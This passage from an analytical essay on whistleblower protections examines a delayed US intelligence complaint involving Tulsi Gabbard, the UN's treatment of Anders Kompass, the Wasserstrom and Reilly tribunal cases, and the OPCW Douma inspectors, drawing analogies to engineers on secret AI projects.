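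Johnson's finding carries weight because she was a career official, not a Gabbard appointee, but it covered only the first allegation. She did not find the second either credible or not credible. In the words that have become public, Fox wrote that if the complaint came to him now, he would "likely determine" that it did not meet the definition of an urgent concern. That is a judgment about the type of allegation, not about whether it is true.

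One of Fox's reasons was that his office had closed the matter in June 2025 and investigated no further, which he thought undercut the claim that it was urgent. This is weak support because his office's decision to stop work cannot show how serious the allegation was, and his letter acknowledged that Johnson's second finding had no legal effect on the complainant's right to go to Congress.

Democrats did not claim that the allegations were true. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said he could not judge them because the copy he saw was so heavily redacted. Himes said after reading the complaint that he had concerns about both its contents and the delay. Bakaj argued that nobody could have fairly reached Cotton's conclusion from the redacted version (Klepper 2026, *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*).

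The members could have settled part of this by reading the intelligence report. They asked for it, but Gabbard's office replied that it could not provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege", the President's claim to keep certain communications from Congress. In a letter published in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026), the two Democrats called the claim unprecedented for a report of this kind. They asked who had asserted the privilege and when, and argued that it could not cover Kushner, who was not a senior official in the administration. Without the report, Congress had to judge the complaint partly on the word of people in the executive branch.

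#### Who caused the delay?

Warner said that the law required Gabbard to send the complaint to Congress within 21 days. Gabbard answered that this limit applies only when the inspector general finds a complaint both urgent and apparently credible, according to Martina in *Gabbard rejects claims she withheld whistleblower complaint from Congress*. She was right, and because Johnson had not found the complaint credible, she had no duty to forward it herself. She did have to tell the complainant how to contact the committees securely, but the statute sets no deadline for that. Dever relied on this when he wrote to Whistleblower Aid that the law "does not provide a timeline". The lawyers replied that no reasonable person would read the missing deadline as permission to wait indefinitely.

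Gabbard says she knew of the complaint in June but thought the matter had ended when the inspector general found it not credible. She says nobody told her until December 4 that the complainant had chosen to go to Congress, and that she then took "immediate action". According to Fox's letter, which supports part of this account, she told him on December 4 that she had not known about the outstanding instructions and promised to provide them as soon as possible.

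Her lawyers may therefore be responsible for the failure in the first six months. The inspector general's office had asked them for instructions on June 6 and at least monthly after that. Fox also blamed the difficulty of clearing officials to read the complaint, a 43-day government shutdown and changes of leadership in Gabbard's office. The shutdown, which began on October 1, can account for only a small part of the delay, and most of the period before it remains unexplained.

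The period after December 4, when Gabbard took 57 days to issue the instructions, is harder for her to explain. Dever told Fox on the day of the meeting that they were waiting for the White House's lawyers to decide whether to assert executive privilege. The White House may have caused much of the delay, but the statute does not make the instructions conditional on a privilege review.

Gabbard approved the complaint's release on January 30, three days before the *Journal* published its story. The newspaper may have been asking her office questions by then, and the lawyers had been pressing since November, so the evidence does not show why she approved it when she did.

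The secrecy of the evidence delayed the complaint, even among the officials who were supposed to help. Dever blamed the complainant for putting highly classified intelligence into the intake form. Whistleblower Aid answered that the original complaint was a single page without such details, and that investigators had asked for the rest. If so, the complainant faced a dilemma that an engineer on a secret AI project could also face. Without evidence, the complaint would probably have failed the credibility test, but the evidence made it too secret for the inspector general's successor to read until late October. Fox wrote that only one earlier urgent-concern complaint, in 2020, had been so sensitive that someone had to carry it to Congress by hand. That precedent shows that delivery was possible, and Bakaj said that such a transfer does not take eight months.

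#### What the complainant could still not do

On February 3 the lawyers told Gabbard that if they had no instructions by February 6, Bakaj would offer the committees an unclassified briefing. Dever's reply reached them on the morning of February 9. He warned that Bakaj or his client could face criminal charges if they revealed classified material in such a briefing, according to AP's *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress*. Bakaj then wrote to the leaders of both committees to ask for help getting an answer.

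Gabbard's office argued that it had met its obligations because Fox had shown the complaint to the Gang of Eight, who had to return it after reading and could not take notes. But the statute gives the complainant the right to submit the complaint by "contacting either or both of the congressional intelligence committees directly". A chart from the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community instead describes this step as submitting the complaint through the inspector general's office, which is closer to what Fox did. The difference between the two routes matters because the complainant disagrees with Fox's summary of the allegations and has had no chance to tell the committees.

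Whistleblower Aid gave Gabbard until February 13 and threatened to sue. The statute bars judicial review, which would probably have been an obstacle to a suit. On February 24 Warner and Himes again asked Gabbard to instruct the complainant. Since then there has been no public sign that the complainant received instructions, met the committees or went to court. No one has reported retaliation by the complainant's agency, but the complainant is anonymous, so a dismissal might not become known.

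Gabbard announced her resignation on May 22, 2026, saying her husband had bone cancer. A source told Reuters the White House had forced her out, but a White House spokesman disputed this, according to Prothom Alo's *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as Trump's top US intelligence official*. Press accounts linked her departure to disagreements over Iran, not to the complaint. She left in June, and the duty to give the complainant instructions passed to her successor.

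#### The step that the accused controlled

The complainant's right to speak to Congress depended on instructions from the official whom the complaint accused, and the law set no deadline for her to give them. She could therefore prevent the complainant from speaking to Congress by delaying, without refusing. Even if her lawyers' inattention and the shutdown caused the entire delay, it affected the complainant in the same way as a deliberate one, and neither the complainant nor the inspector general could do anything except ask again.

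The same dependence weakened the inspector general's office. In May 2025, while the complaint was still incomplete, Gabbard placed her adviser Dennis Kirk in that office, where he continued to report to her. Her press secretary said Kirk had found "overwhelming and intentional politicization" there. House Oversight Democrats (2025) asked Johnson for assurances that Gabbard's actions had not compromised the inspector general's work on a separate matter, officials' use of a messaging app to discuss military operations. There is no evidence that Kirk handled the complaint, but the complainant had kept the first filing vague for fear of who might read it.

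Fox had been a senior adviser to Gabbard before he became inspector general, according to his official biography at ODNI, her former office. He still kept asking for the instructions and took the complaint to Congress. He disagreed with Johnson's view that it was urgent, but wrote that he had to respect his predecessor's lawful decision. This is to his credit, but much depended on timing. The inspector general alone now decides what is urgent, so if Fox had held the post in June 2025, the complaint would probably have gone no further.

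The committees themselves could have pressed for the instructions. The complainant's lawyers had copied them on the letter of November 21, so they knew of the problem more than two months before Fox delivered the complaint. In 2019 a chairman hostile to the President issued a subpoena four days after learning that a complaint existed. In 2025 the President's party led both committees, and their chairmen later sided with Gabbard. Warner and Himes, who were in the minority, could write letters but could not issue a subpoena on their own.

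The seven-day deadline in the Senate committee's bill would close the gap in the statute but would not by itself give members the underlying evidence. Under current law, 238 days passed between the complainant's request and the instructions to Fox. If the complaint had warned of an AI model due for release within a month, Congress would have learned of it about seven months after the release.

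## The Anders Kompass case

Anders Kompass gave a foreign government evidence that its soldiers had sexually abused children, and the UN spent nine months investigating him for it. Most of the facts come from two orders that the UN Dispute Tribunal issued in 2015 and from an outside panel's findings, which the United Nations published as *Report of an independent review on sexual exploitation and abuse* (2016). Marie Deschamps, a former judge of Canada's Supreme Court, chaired the three-member panel, which finished its work in December 2015, before the investigation of Kompass ended.

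### How the report reached France

In the spring of 2014, a human rights officer on a temporary posting in the Central African Republic heard from a local charity that soldiers were abusing children at a camp for displaced people in Bangui, the capital. Between May 19 and June 24, she and staff of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, interviewed six boys aged 8 to 13, who described soldiers sexually abusing them or other children in exchange for small amounts of food or money. Most of the soldiers they described belonged to Sangaris, a French force that the Security Council had authorized but the UN did not command.

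The officer says she warned several senior French officers in May, without giving details that would identify the children. They apparently did nothing. Her superior, the head of the UN mission's human rights section, had approved the interviews but wanted to keep the results quiet. Chad had recently withdrawn its troops after the section reported abuses by them, and he expected similar trouble with France. He also feared the accused soldiers might take revenge on the children. He twice put the allegations into longer reports about abuses by other forces, where they attracted no attention. Babacar Gaye, the head of the mission, received the first report on June 1 and took no effective action.

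On June 26 the officer emailed her notes to a colleague in Geneva without telling her superior. In mid-July they reached Kompass, a Swede who directed field operations at the UN human rights office. On July 23 he told France's deputy ambassador in Geneva about the allegations. The French asked for the notes, and he gave them a copy that included the children's names. On July 29 the French defense ministry alerted prosecutors in Paris, who ordered a preliminary investigation, and French investigators worked in Bangui from August 1 to 8.

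On August 7, according to the panel, Kompass told his supervisor, Deputy High Commissioner Flavia Pansieri, what he had done and gave her a copy of the notes. The UN's lawyers later told the tribunal that it was disputed whether he had volunteered this information that summer.

### The attempt to remove him

Navi Pillay was High Commissioner for Human Rights when Kompass went to the French, and Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein succeeded her in September 2014. Zeid had written an influential UN report on sexual abuse by peacekeepers in 2005, but he was also worried about leaks. In October 2014 his office asked OIOS, the UN's internal investigators, to find out whether Kompass had passed confidential information to another government in an unrelated matter.

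Pansieri says she mentioned to Zeid that same month that the notes had been transferred. Zeid learned on March 6, 2015, that Kompass was responsible. Four days later he heard that OIOS would probably drop the unrelated case for lack of proof. On March 12 Pansieri, acting for Zeid, asked Kompass to resign, and he refused. Kompass said she told him that Hervé Ladsous, the head of UN peacekeeping, also wanted him to go. The UN did not contest this claim when the tribunal first heard Kompass's case, but Pansieri and Ladsous denied it to the panel, which found no corroboration.

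Susana Malcorra, the Secretary-General's chief of staff, then helped Zeid arrange a meeting on March 20 during a retreat in Turin. The participants included Carman Lapointe, the head of OIOS, and the director of the Ethics Office. They collected statements and discussed Kompass again on April 8. The next day the Ethics Office director suggested asking Kompass to clarify what had happened, but Zeid had already requested a formal investigation. Lapointe ordered it herself within hours.

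Zeid also asked for Kompass to be put on leave because he might destroy evidence, but asked the administration to wait a week until he was back from a trip. Kompass learned of both decisions on April 17. *The Guardian* reported the story on April 29, and Kompass applied to the Dispute Tribunal the same day.

### The case against Kompass

The notes were raw interview records that named the children, witnesses and the UN staff who had conducted the interviews. Kompass gave the notes to the government whose soldiers the children were accusing. The children still lived in the camp, and French troops were still in Bangui. UN human rights staff must avoid harming the people who confide in them and must protect their privacy, and they do not usually share interview notes with outsiders.

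Lapointe wrote in an email that the proper procedure required the High Commissioner's specific authorization, a redacted version of the report and a formal diplomatic note to go with it, and that Kompass knew this. He was also not fully open afterward. On August 5, 2014, he told the head of the human rights section in Bangui that he had informed the French "orally and informally", without mentioning the written notes. Some colleagues suspected that he was seeking a government's support for a promotion.

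The panel found no evidence of a selfish motive, and OIOS closed the unrelated leak investigation in June 2015 without finding misconduct. On the question of authority, the panel said that UN policies encourage human rights staff to share information about abuses with governments, through what the policies call "quiet diplomacy". Kompass's job description included informal meetings with officials. UN human rights staff in several regions told the panel that they routinely followed up on abuses this way and could not work well without it.

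The panel called the complaint about the children's names overstated. Many officials had known since the summer of 2014 that France had the names, and nobody had asked for an investigation or moved the children to safety. UNICEF had treated the disclosure as a "procedural mistake". These responses are good evidence that the misconduct charge was an afterthought, but weaker evidence that the children were safe, because the panel condemned some of the same officials for neglecting them.

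The panel accepted part of the criticism. It said Kompass should have obtained a written promise that the French would protect the children's identities, rather than rely on a spoken assurance, and that he should have been open in writing about sharing the notes. But it credited him with prompting strong and immediate action by France, which the officer's general warnings in May had not achieved.

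It is uncertain whether the French needed the names to open their inquiry. Kompass told the tribunal that he handed over the notes on July 30, a day after the defense ministry had alerted the prosecutors. If his date is right, the conversation on July 23 may have been enough. The notes did help the investigators once they reached Bangui, where they had contacted two of the interviewers by August 4. The person who complained about Gabbard faced a similar choice between a vague report and one with sensitive evidence.

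### What the tribunal decided

Kompass won a limited victory. In the United Nations Dispute Tribunal's *Order on an Application for Suspension of Action* (2015), Judge Thomas Laker suspended Kompass's leave on May 5, six days after he applied. To do so, the judge had to find that there were serious doubts about whether the decision was lawful, that the matter was urgent, and that the decision would cause irreparable harm.

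He found two reasons to doubt the decision. The acting head of the UN Office at Geneva had put Kompass on leave, but apparently had authority only over that office's own staff, and Kompass worked for the human rights office, a separate body. The stated grounds were also weak. The rules allowed leave if a staff member might endanger others or the UN, or might destroy or conceal evidence. Kompass had never denied giving the French the notes, and he had already had five weeks to destroy evidence since Pansieri asked him to resign.

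The UN's lawyers had a substantial concern that Kompass might interfere with witnesses. He supervised field staff, and the officer who wrote the notes had said she feared "problems" because of the reporting lines. Laker replied that there was no sign that Kompass meant to interfere, and that he could contact witnesses just as easily while on leave. The lawyers also argued that Kompass was on full pay and would recover his reputation if investigators cleared him. Laker disagreed, because the suspension was already public and was damaging Kompass's reputation while it lasted.

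The order applied only until the UN had reviewed the decision internally. On May 14 the UN told Kompass that it had withdrawn the leave. It did not stop the investigation, so he went back to the tribunal in July.

This time Kompass lost. In the United Nations Dispute Tribunal's *Order on a Motion for Interim Measures* (2015), issued on July 10, Laker held that opening an investigation is only a preparatory step, which staff normally cannot challenge. He thought an exception might be possible for an obvious and fundamental flaw, but found no such flaw. Kompass's lawyers cited an email in which Lapointe wrote that "ignorance will not be an excuse", along with her discussions with Zeid. Laker thought she might only have been explaining why an investigation was justified. He accepted that she had departed from her office's usual practice, but she had the legal authority to do so and had cited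 the political sensitivity of the case. He considered this reason plausible partly because of the press coverage, although Lapointe had opened the investigation almost three weeks before *The Guardian* published its story.

Neither order decided whether giving France the notes was misconduct or a protected disclosure. Kompass also argued that the leave was a disguised punishment for refusing to resign, but the May order did not decide that either.

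### What the panel found about the UN

Five months later the panel reached a harsher conclusion about Lapointe, finding that she had abused her authority by joining the discussions about Kompass and then opening the investigation without her office's normal screening. The conclusions differ largely because Laker was looking for an obvious flaw at an early stage, whereas the panel could interview officials and had to judge their conduct as a whole.

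It defined abuse of authority as a seriously improper use of an official's position that harmed a person or the organization, and found three cases:

| Official | Conduct the panel criticized | Abuse of authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Babacar Gaye, head of the UN mission | Repeatedly learned of the allegations and took no effective action | Yes |
| Head of the mission's human rights section | Hid the allegations in broader reports and did not pursue them | Yes |
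| Carman Lapointe, head of OIOS | Compromised her independence, then opened the investigation herself | Yes |
| Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, High Commissioner | Assumed that Kompass had a personal motive and was determined to have him investigated | No |
| Susana Malcorra, the Secretary-General's chief of staff | Brought the heads of independent offices into a meeting about him | No |
| Director of the Ethics Office | Discussed disciplining a man who might later ask her office for protection | No |
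| Hervé Ladsous, head of peacekeeping | Accepted troops accused of serious abuses into the UN mission | No |

A senior officer in the Secretary-General's office also confirmed in writing that he had told the Deputy Secretary-General about the allegations, when he had not. The panel made no finding of abuse against him because it did not think he had caused the harm that followed.

The panel's reasoning about Zeid is generous. It held that he had only made requests, and that officials of comparable rank could be expected to decide for themselves. Yet it also found that Lapointe had failed to do so. By that standard, a senior official can start an unjustified investigation without abusing his authority if someone of similar rank approves it. The panel did accept that Zeid wanted to stop what he saw as a persistent problem of leaks.

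The children received little help. UNICEF referred them to a local organization, which met them once, for two hours, in July 2014. Nobody arranged medical examinations until May 2015, after the press had reported the story. UNICEF also did not look for the other victims the boys had mentioned. The panel called the UN's overall response a "gross institutional failure".

UN lawyers also slowed the French inquiry. When the investigators asked to interview the human rights officer, the UN's legal office invoked her immunity and asked for written questions. It told her not to reveal identities or details of events, although it knew the French already had the unredacted notes. The Secretary-General waived her immunity in July 2015, almost a year after the first request. The panel recommended that the UN normally let its staff testify in such cases.

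### What happened to the officials

Gaye resigned in August 2015, at Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's request, after further allegations of abuse by peacekeepers in the country. Lapointe's fixed five-year term ended in September, so both had left before the panel reported. Pansieri had resigned in July, citing her health. Malcorra left in December to become Argentina's foreign minister and ran unsuccessfully for Secretary-General the following year. Zeid served until his term ended in 2018.

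OIOS cleared Kompass of the misconduct charge in January 2016. The investigators' report was not made public, so it is not known how they weighed the complaint about the children's names. He went back to work under Zeid, who had tried to remove him, and resigned in June. He blamed the UN's failure to express regret and the "complete impunity" of officials found to have abused their authority. He returned to Sweden's foreign service, which later sent him to Guatemala as ambassador.

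Kompass therefore chose to leave, and no tribunal found that the UN had forced him out. But it is reasonable to say that the UN drove him out, because it demanded his resignation, publicly suspended him, investigated him for nine months and did not apologize when he was cleared.

### A protected disclosure, or part of his job?

The 2005 bulletin would probably not have protected Kompass, because the soldiers he reported were not UN staff. He could have described his report as being about the UN officials who had failed to act, but he had not used it to accuse them.

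He would also have had to meet the conditions for reporting outside the UN. The danger to the children was serious enough, and the panel found no sign that he had acted for personal gain. But he would have had difficulty showing that he could not use internal channels. The head of the section in Bangui had hidden the allegations, which suggests that a report sent back through him would not have been acted on. However, Kompass, as a director in Geneva, could have gone to Pillay or to OIOS, and there is no indication that he expected either to punish him or to conceal the evidence.

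Kompass had a strong reason not to wait, because one boy had described abuse that was still going on. A six-month wait for an internal answer would have lasted into January 2015, but French investigators were in Bangui nine days after he spoke to their diplomat.

In his written statement of March 2015, Kompass said he had been doing his job and had told his supervisor. He did not claim to be a whistleblower. But according to Pansieri, he had warned her at their meeting on March 12 that the public would react badly to such treatment of a whistleblower. He never asked the Ethics Office for protection, so it never had to rule on whether he was one. If he had asked, its director would have had to judge a dispute she had already discussed with the man Kompass was accusing.

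The panel's finding that Kompass had acted within his authority is the clearest answer anyone gave, but it depended heavily on his rank and duties. The human rights officer could have cited some of the same policies in her defense, since they encourage staff in general to raise abuses with governments. An accountant or software engineer at the UN could not have said that talking to ambassadors was part of the job.

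### How the French inquiry ended

French authorities interviewed the children at the French embassy in Bangui in June 2015. In 2017 prosecutors recommended dismissing the case without charges. They said the children's accounts varied too much to support charges against particular soldiers, but that they could not rule out that abuse had taken place. The investigating judges in Paris dismissed the case in January 2018 without charging any soldier.

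The UN's delays may have contributed to this result. Doctors first examined the children in May 2015, at least 11 months after the last abuse the boys had described. The panel had warned in 2015 that the lack of prompt examinations and the dispute over immunity might have deprived the prosecutors of evidence. No one can know whether the prosecutors would have brought charges if the UN had acted sooner, because the children's accounts might have differed anyway.

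The dismissal also does not show that Kompass was wrong to go to the French. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds for suspicion, not the proof against identified individuals that a court needs, and the officer who interviewed the children had found them credible.

### How the case fares on the four tests

The French prosecutors who received the report had no reason to protect the UN officials who had kept the allegations quiet. They were less clearly independent of the accused soldiers, because the investigators came from the gendarmerie, a police force that belongs to the French armed forces. There is no evidence that this affected the outcome, but a government that investigates its own personnel invites suspicion.

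France also had the power to put its soldiers on trial. The UN did not, though it could have pressed France to stop the abuse and moved the children to safety.

No government prosecuted Kompass, and the UN paid his salary during the suspension. He returned to his post within a month but resigned a year later. His position was also less secure than his rank suggests, because his fixed-term contract was due to expire on July 8, 2015, in the middle of the investigation. He was still a director when the tribunal ruled two days later, so the UN must have renewed the contract. If the UN had let it lapse, he would have had to show that the investigation was the reason.

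It is unclear whether Kompass's report stopped the misconduct. The boys described abuse that took place no later than June 2014, before Kompass spoke to the French, and nobody has established whether the inquiry deterred other soldiers. The panel heard of many later violations implicating peacekeepers in the country. UN officials continued to neglect the children for ten months after Kompass went to the French, and stopped only after the press reported it.

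### What Kompass could count on, and what he could not

Any staff member in his position could have asked the tribunal to suspend the leave, and the judge could do so within days without deciding the whole dispute. Lawyers from the UN's Office of Staff Legal Assistance represented Kompass for free, and the tribunal published its orders. A US intelligence employee whose agency suspends her clearance has nothing comparable.

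No rule guaranteed that anyone would examine the conduct of the officials who had acted against him. Ban appointed the panel in June 2015, after weeks of press coverage about the abuse and about Kompass. Leaked emails had shown Lapointe discussing the case with other senior officials. Without the coverage, OIOS would probably have kept investigating Kompass while nobody investigated Lapointe.

His nationality and rank also helped. According to press reports, a Swedish ambassador warned UN officials against forcing him out, and Sweden could offer him another career. A junior employee on a short contract, from a country that did not want to quarrel with the UN or France, would have had the same right to go to the tribunal but much less outside support.

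Finally, Kompass depended on France being willing to investigate its own soldiers. If the deputy ambassador had done nothing, the UN could not have prosecuted them, and Kompass would have broken confidentiality without achieving anything.

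## Other cases in international organizations

Anders Kompass was a director who had the Swedish government's support, and he kept his post until he chose to leave. James Wasserstrom, an American official in the UN mission in Kosovo, and Emma Reilly, a mid-level human rights officer in Geneva, had less protection. So did two inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a body in The Hague separate from the UN, who disputed its findings on a gas attack in Syria.

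### James Wasserstrom

Wasserstrom ran the office that oversaw publicly owned companies in Kosovo, which the UN governed after the 1999 war. In 2007 he told OIOS that he suspected senior UN officials and local politicians of corruption involving a planned power station. The UN mission then decided to close his office. Its police also began investigating him for a possible conflict of interest over outside work.

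Officials stopped Wasserstrom at the border, took his passport, and searched his car and home. They sealed his office for a long time and put up a poster with his photograph at the entrances to the mission's headquarters to keep him out. When he complained of retaliation, the Ethics Office sent the case to OIOS. According to the UN Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2014-UNAT-457* (2014), the OIOS investigators thought these measures "appeared to be excessive" for an administrative matter, but found no evidence that they were retaliatory. In April 2008 the Ethics Office told Wasserstrom that it had found no retaliation.

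The UN Dispute Tribunal ruled for him in 2012, holding that the Ethics Office should have questioned the OIOS report. In 2013 it awarded him $50,000 in damages and $15,000 in costs, far below the millions he had asked for. Both sides appealed, and on June 27, 2014, the Appeals Tribunal reversed the ruling and cancelled the damages.

Wasserstrom won in the lower tribunal by challenging the Ethics Office's finding that there was no retaliation, but on appeal it turned out that judges could not review that finding. The Appeals Tribunal did not decide that he had been treated properly. UN judges can review only an administrative decision, which must directly affect a staff member's terms or conditions of appointment, as a United Nations summary of another 2014 case explains. The Ethics Office only makes recommendations, so its finding did not legally change anything for Wasserstrom, although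 in practice it ended his claim to protection.

The 2017 rules kept this obstacle. In one of Reilly's cases, the UN Appeals Tribunal said section 10.3 of the new bulletin was meant to reflect its existing case law. The alternate chair's review would not have helped Wasserstrom either, because his claim had already passed the prima facie stage.

A staff member in Wasserstrom's position today would have to challenge the acts themselves, since "only actual retaliatory actions or decisions have direct legal consequences". Sealing his office and barring him from headquarters might qualify. A police search of a home is harder to describe as a decision about someone's job. The usual 60-day limit would also apply, but Wasserstrom waited about ten months to learn what the investigators had found.

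The appeals judges still let Wasserstrom keep the $15,000 in costs. They called the UN lawyers' refusal to obey the lower tribunal's orders to produce documents "frivolous and vexatious", according to the United Nations' *2014-UNAT-457, Wasserstorm*, an official summary that misspells his name. In a different dismissal case, the appeals judges again found it troubling that the Secretary-General had expressly refused an order to produce documents, according to another United Nations summary. The lower tribunal had not mentioned the refusal, and the appeals judges accepted that it did not have to hold the refusal against the Secretary-General. A whistleblower's right to a hearing is worth less if the organization can withhold its files with so little consequence.

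### Emma Reilly

Activists who want to speak at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva have to register beforehand. In early 2013 Reilly learned that when Chinese diplomats asked before sessions whether particular activists had registered, the UN human rights office told them. She believed this put the activists and their families in danger. In her written evidence to the UK Parliament, *Instrumentalisation of the United Nations by the People’s Republic of China (PRC)*, Reilly says the office had refused to give Turkey the same information the year before.

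The UN has never accepted Reilly's description. UN Watch, which campaigns against the practice, reports in *A history of Tistounet's dirty tricks campaign* that Stéphane Dujarric, the Secretary-General's spokesman, said in February 2021 that the office had stopped confirming names in 2015. A week later he said the practice had never put any activist at risk, according to Scoop's *Whistleblower Rejects UN Denial That It Handed Names Of Dissidents To China*. His account of when it stopped is doubtful, because Reilly testified to the UN Dispute Tribunal that the UN's own lawyers had told an earlier hearing that it had not.

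The tribunal also heard an activist who said that the authorities had used his brother to press him to stop his work, and had restricted the brother to his city for months in 2019. The UN did not seriously contest this. The evidence supports Reilly's fear but does not prove that a confirmation from the UN led to any particular reprisal. Nobody at the UN had investigated the practice. When management appointed a panel in 2019 to examine Reilly's complaints against two officials, it told the panel to leave out the allegation about China.

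Reilly says that UN ethics officers defended the practice by citing the Kompass case, reasoning that if Kompass could give France the names of abused children, an official could give China the names of activists. The analogy is poor, because France needed the names to investigate crimes against the children, while China had an interest in silencing the activists. But it shows that a ruling in favor of one whistleblower can be used against another if the ruling rests on an official's discretion to share information rather than on the reason for sharing it.

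#### Her requests for protection

Reilly first asked the Ethics Office for protection in July 2016. It found no prima facie case, and a later review agreed. She asked again in 2019, and the Ethics Office turned her down because it saw no link between her protected report and her transfer. In that report she had accused a former deputy head of the human rights office of misrepresenting academic qualifications.

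In July 2020 the alternate chair reviewed the second request and disagreed. He found a prima facie case of retaliation, which he thought had been constant since 2013, and recommended a suitable post for her. If the human rights office refused, he wanted an investigation. An under-secretary-general, acting for the Secretary-General, rejected his report for these reasons:

- He had reopened matters that the Ethics Office and the tribunals had already decided.
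- He had not asked management for its comments, as the bulletin requires.
- He had recommended permanent remedies before anyone had investigated whether retaliation had occurred.

The director of the Ethics Office still thought that someone should investigate, and he proposed an outside investigator because OIOS would at least appear to have a conflict of interest. The under-secretary-general instead sent the case to OIOS, which declined it in January 2021, saying that the alternate chair had exceeded his powers. A new alternate chair then started again and found no prima facie case.

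Reilly challenged both the refusal to investigate and the decision to start a new review. In judgment 2025-UNAT-1560, the Appeals Tribunal held that the Ethics Office had decided on the new review by itself, after exchanges with management that did not amount to instructions. The Tribunal therefore could not review that decision, the same reason Wasserstrom had lost. It could review the refusal to investigate, but found it lawful because a flawed report could not support a valid referral. It did not decide whether anyone had retaliated against Reilly, whether her later dismissal was lawful, or whether the human rights office had endangered activists.

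The alternate chair had made mistakes, including the serious one of hearing only one side. A defective review is usually remedied by a proper one, which Reilly received. The ruling nevertheless weakens a step that looks automatic in the bulletin. The Ethics Office must refer a prima facie case to OIOS, but OIOS need not investigate if it considers the referral unlawful, and a judge may take years to decide whether OIOS was right.

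In a companion case, the UN Appeals Tribunal considered who could reject the alternate chair's recommendations. The lower tribunal had found a gap in the bulletin, which gave no one this power at that stage, and had upheld the rejection on grounds of fairness. The appeals judges relied on the rules for permanent remedies, which give the Secretary-General the final say if a department does not respond satisfactorily. The human rights office had not responded for about two months, and the judges treated its silence as a refusal. On this reasoning, a department that ignores a recommendation to protect someone helps to send it to the Secretary-General, who can make a final decision to reject it.

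#### Her dismissal

In June 2020 management ordered Reilly to stop discussing her complaints with governments and the press. She continued, believing the order was illegal. The High Commissioner reported her to OIOS, and in November 2021 the UN removed her. The removal letter cited "unauthorised communications with external parties", according to The Irish Times' *China, the UN Human Rights Office and the Irish whistleblower*.

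In 2023 the UN Dispute Tribunal considered Reilly's conduct in two parts. Judge Margaret Tibulya held that the bulletin protected her letters to member states and the European Union, because she had reason to think they were necessary to protect activists' safety, she had been raising the matter internally since 2013, and the UN had not told her in writing the status of the matter. The judge also rejected the argument that the order of June 2020 had ended this right, which means that management cannot remove the protection for a report to outsiders merely by forbidding it.

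The bulletin did not protect Reilly's public statements. She had posted or shared more than 300 messages on Twitter and given at least ten interviews, in which she accused officials of complicity in genocide and, in the judge's view, set out to damage the UN. Tibulya held that this was a public campaign, not a report of misconduct, and that it justified the dismissal on its own. Because the judgment was based on the scale and tone of the campaign, it does not settle whether one factual disclosure to a journalist would be protected. On a joint AI project with similar rules, an engineer who had gone years without an answer would be much safer writing to a member government than giving an interview.

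Tibulya also found that the investigation of Reilly had been unfair in two ways. One member of the panel had been found by another UN body to have abused a disciplinary investigation to retaliate against a staff member. The panel had also failed to interview Reilly's witnesses or consider her reasons, although Reilly had refused eight invitations to an interview. Tibulya decided that these faults made no difference, because she had now considered Reilly's arguments herself.

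Judge Tibulya accepted that Reilly perceived a threat and that the evidence supported this perception, which was enough for protection. Reilly overstated this when she told Parliament that the judge had confirmed the danger and the truth of her reports. Reilly did not appeal, so the Appeals Tribunal has not reviewed the part of the judgment that favors whistleblowers.

### The Douma inspectors

The OPCW is the closest existing parallel to a joint AI project that guards secret technical data. Its member states created it to enforce the 1997 treaty banning chemical weapons, and they admit its inspectors to their military sites and chemical plants. The treaty's annex on confidentiality requires staff to sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. Managers must consider an employee's record of protecting secrets when they assess her work. After a serious breach, the organization's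 Director-General may waive the employee's immunity so that a national court can try her. The founders of a joint AI project could copy these provisions almost word for word.

On April 7, 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government for a chemical attack and bombed Syrian sites a week later, before the OPCW's inspectors had reached the scene. Syria and its ally Russia said the rebels had staged the attack. In its final report, in March 2019, the OPCW's fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

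#### What the inspectors disputed

A chemist on the mission, whom the organization later called Inspector B, was the first to object. In June 2018 he complained to managers that a draft interim report overstated the evidence for chlorine. He argued that laboratories had found only traces of chlorine compounds and that the draft left out doubts about whether chlorine could explain the victims' symptoms. The interim report that the OPCW published two weeks later was more cautious about chlorine, so his internal complaint had some effect. He left the organization that August.

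The second objection concerned two gas cylinders found in damaged buildings. Ian Henderson, an inspection team leader whom the organization called Inspector A, wrote an engineering assessment in February 2019. He concluded that both cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. That would support the Russian account, because only the government side had aircraft. The mission did not use his assessment, and an academic group published a leaked copy in May 2019. According to an email that WikiLeaks released that December, a senior manager had ordered staff to remove the document and all traces of it from the registry.

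Fernando Arias, the Director-General, said that Henderson's assessment pointed to who was responsible, which was outside the mission's mandate, and that the organization had given it to the team that did examine responsibility. This explains only part of the omission, because the final report discussed whether falling cylinders could have caused the damage and relied on outside engineers who thought they could. The report would have informed readers better if it had mentioned the contrary assessment and said why the mission rejected it.

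Later evidence favors the organization on the substance of the dispute. In January 2023 its attribution team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people. The team considered and rejected the possibility that the attack was staged. It was not a fully independent check, because it belonged to the same organization as the mission, but it had more evidence and more time than either inspector.

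#### The 2020 inquiry

After the leak, the OPCW investigated breaches of confidentiality, and Arias published the results in February 2020. The investigators found that both men had broken their duty to protect confidential information. They said that Henderson had not been a member of the fact-finding mission and had played only a minor supporting role, although he had helped at some of the sites in Douma. Inspector B had belonged to the mission but had never gone to Douma, and most of the analysis took place after he left.

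Arias refused to call them whistleblowers. He described them as "individuals who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence" and said they had acted on incomplete information.

His objection does not answer the inspectors' claim that managers had suppressed findings, which is an allegation of misconduct whoever was right about the cylinders. It would be a good objection if they had complained only that the mission misread the evidence, since a scientific disagreement is not misconduct. Being wrong does not disqualify a whistleblower under the US or UN rules, which require only a reasonable belief. The two men's disclosures outside the organization are a separate question, and the breach of secrecy weighs heavily against protecting those.

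The inquiry was about the breaches, so it could not settle the allegation of suppression. It gave the official responsible for the disputed report findings on the inspectors' conduct but not on his managers' conduct. If an AI engineer took her doubts about a safety test outside a joint project, the project could likewise investigate the leak and perhaps give the test no further attention.

#### How governments used the affair

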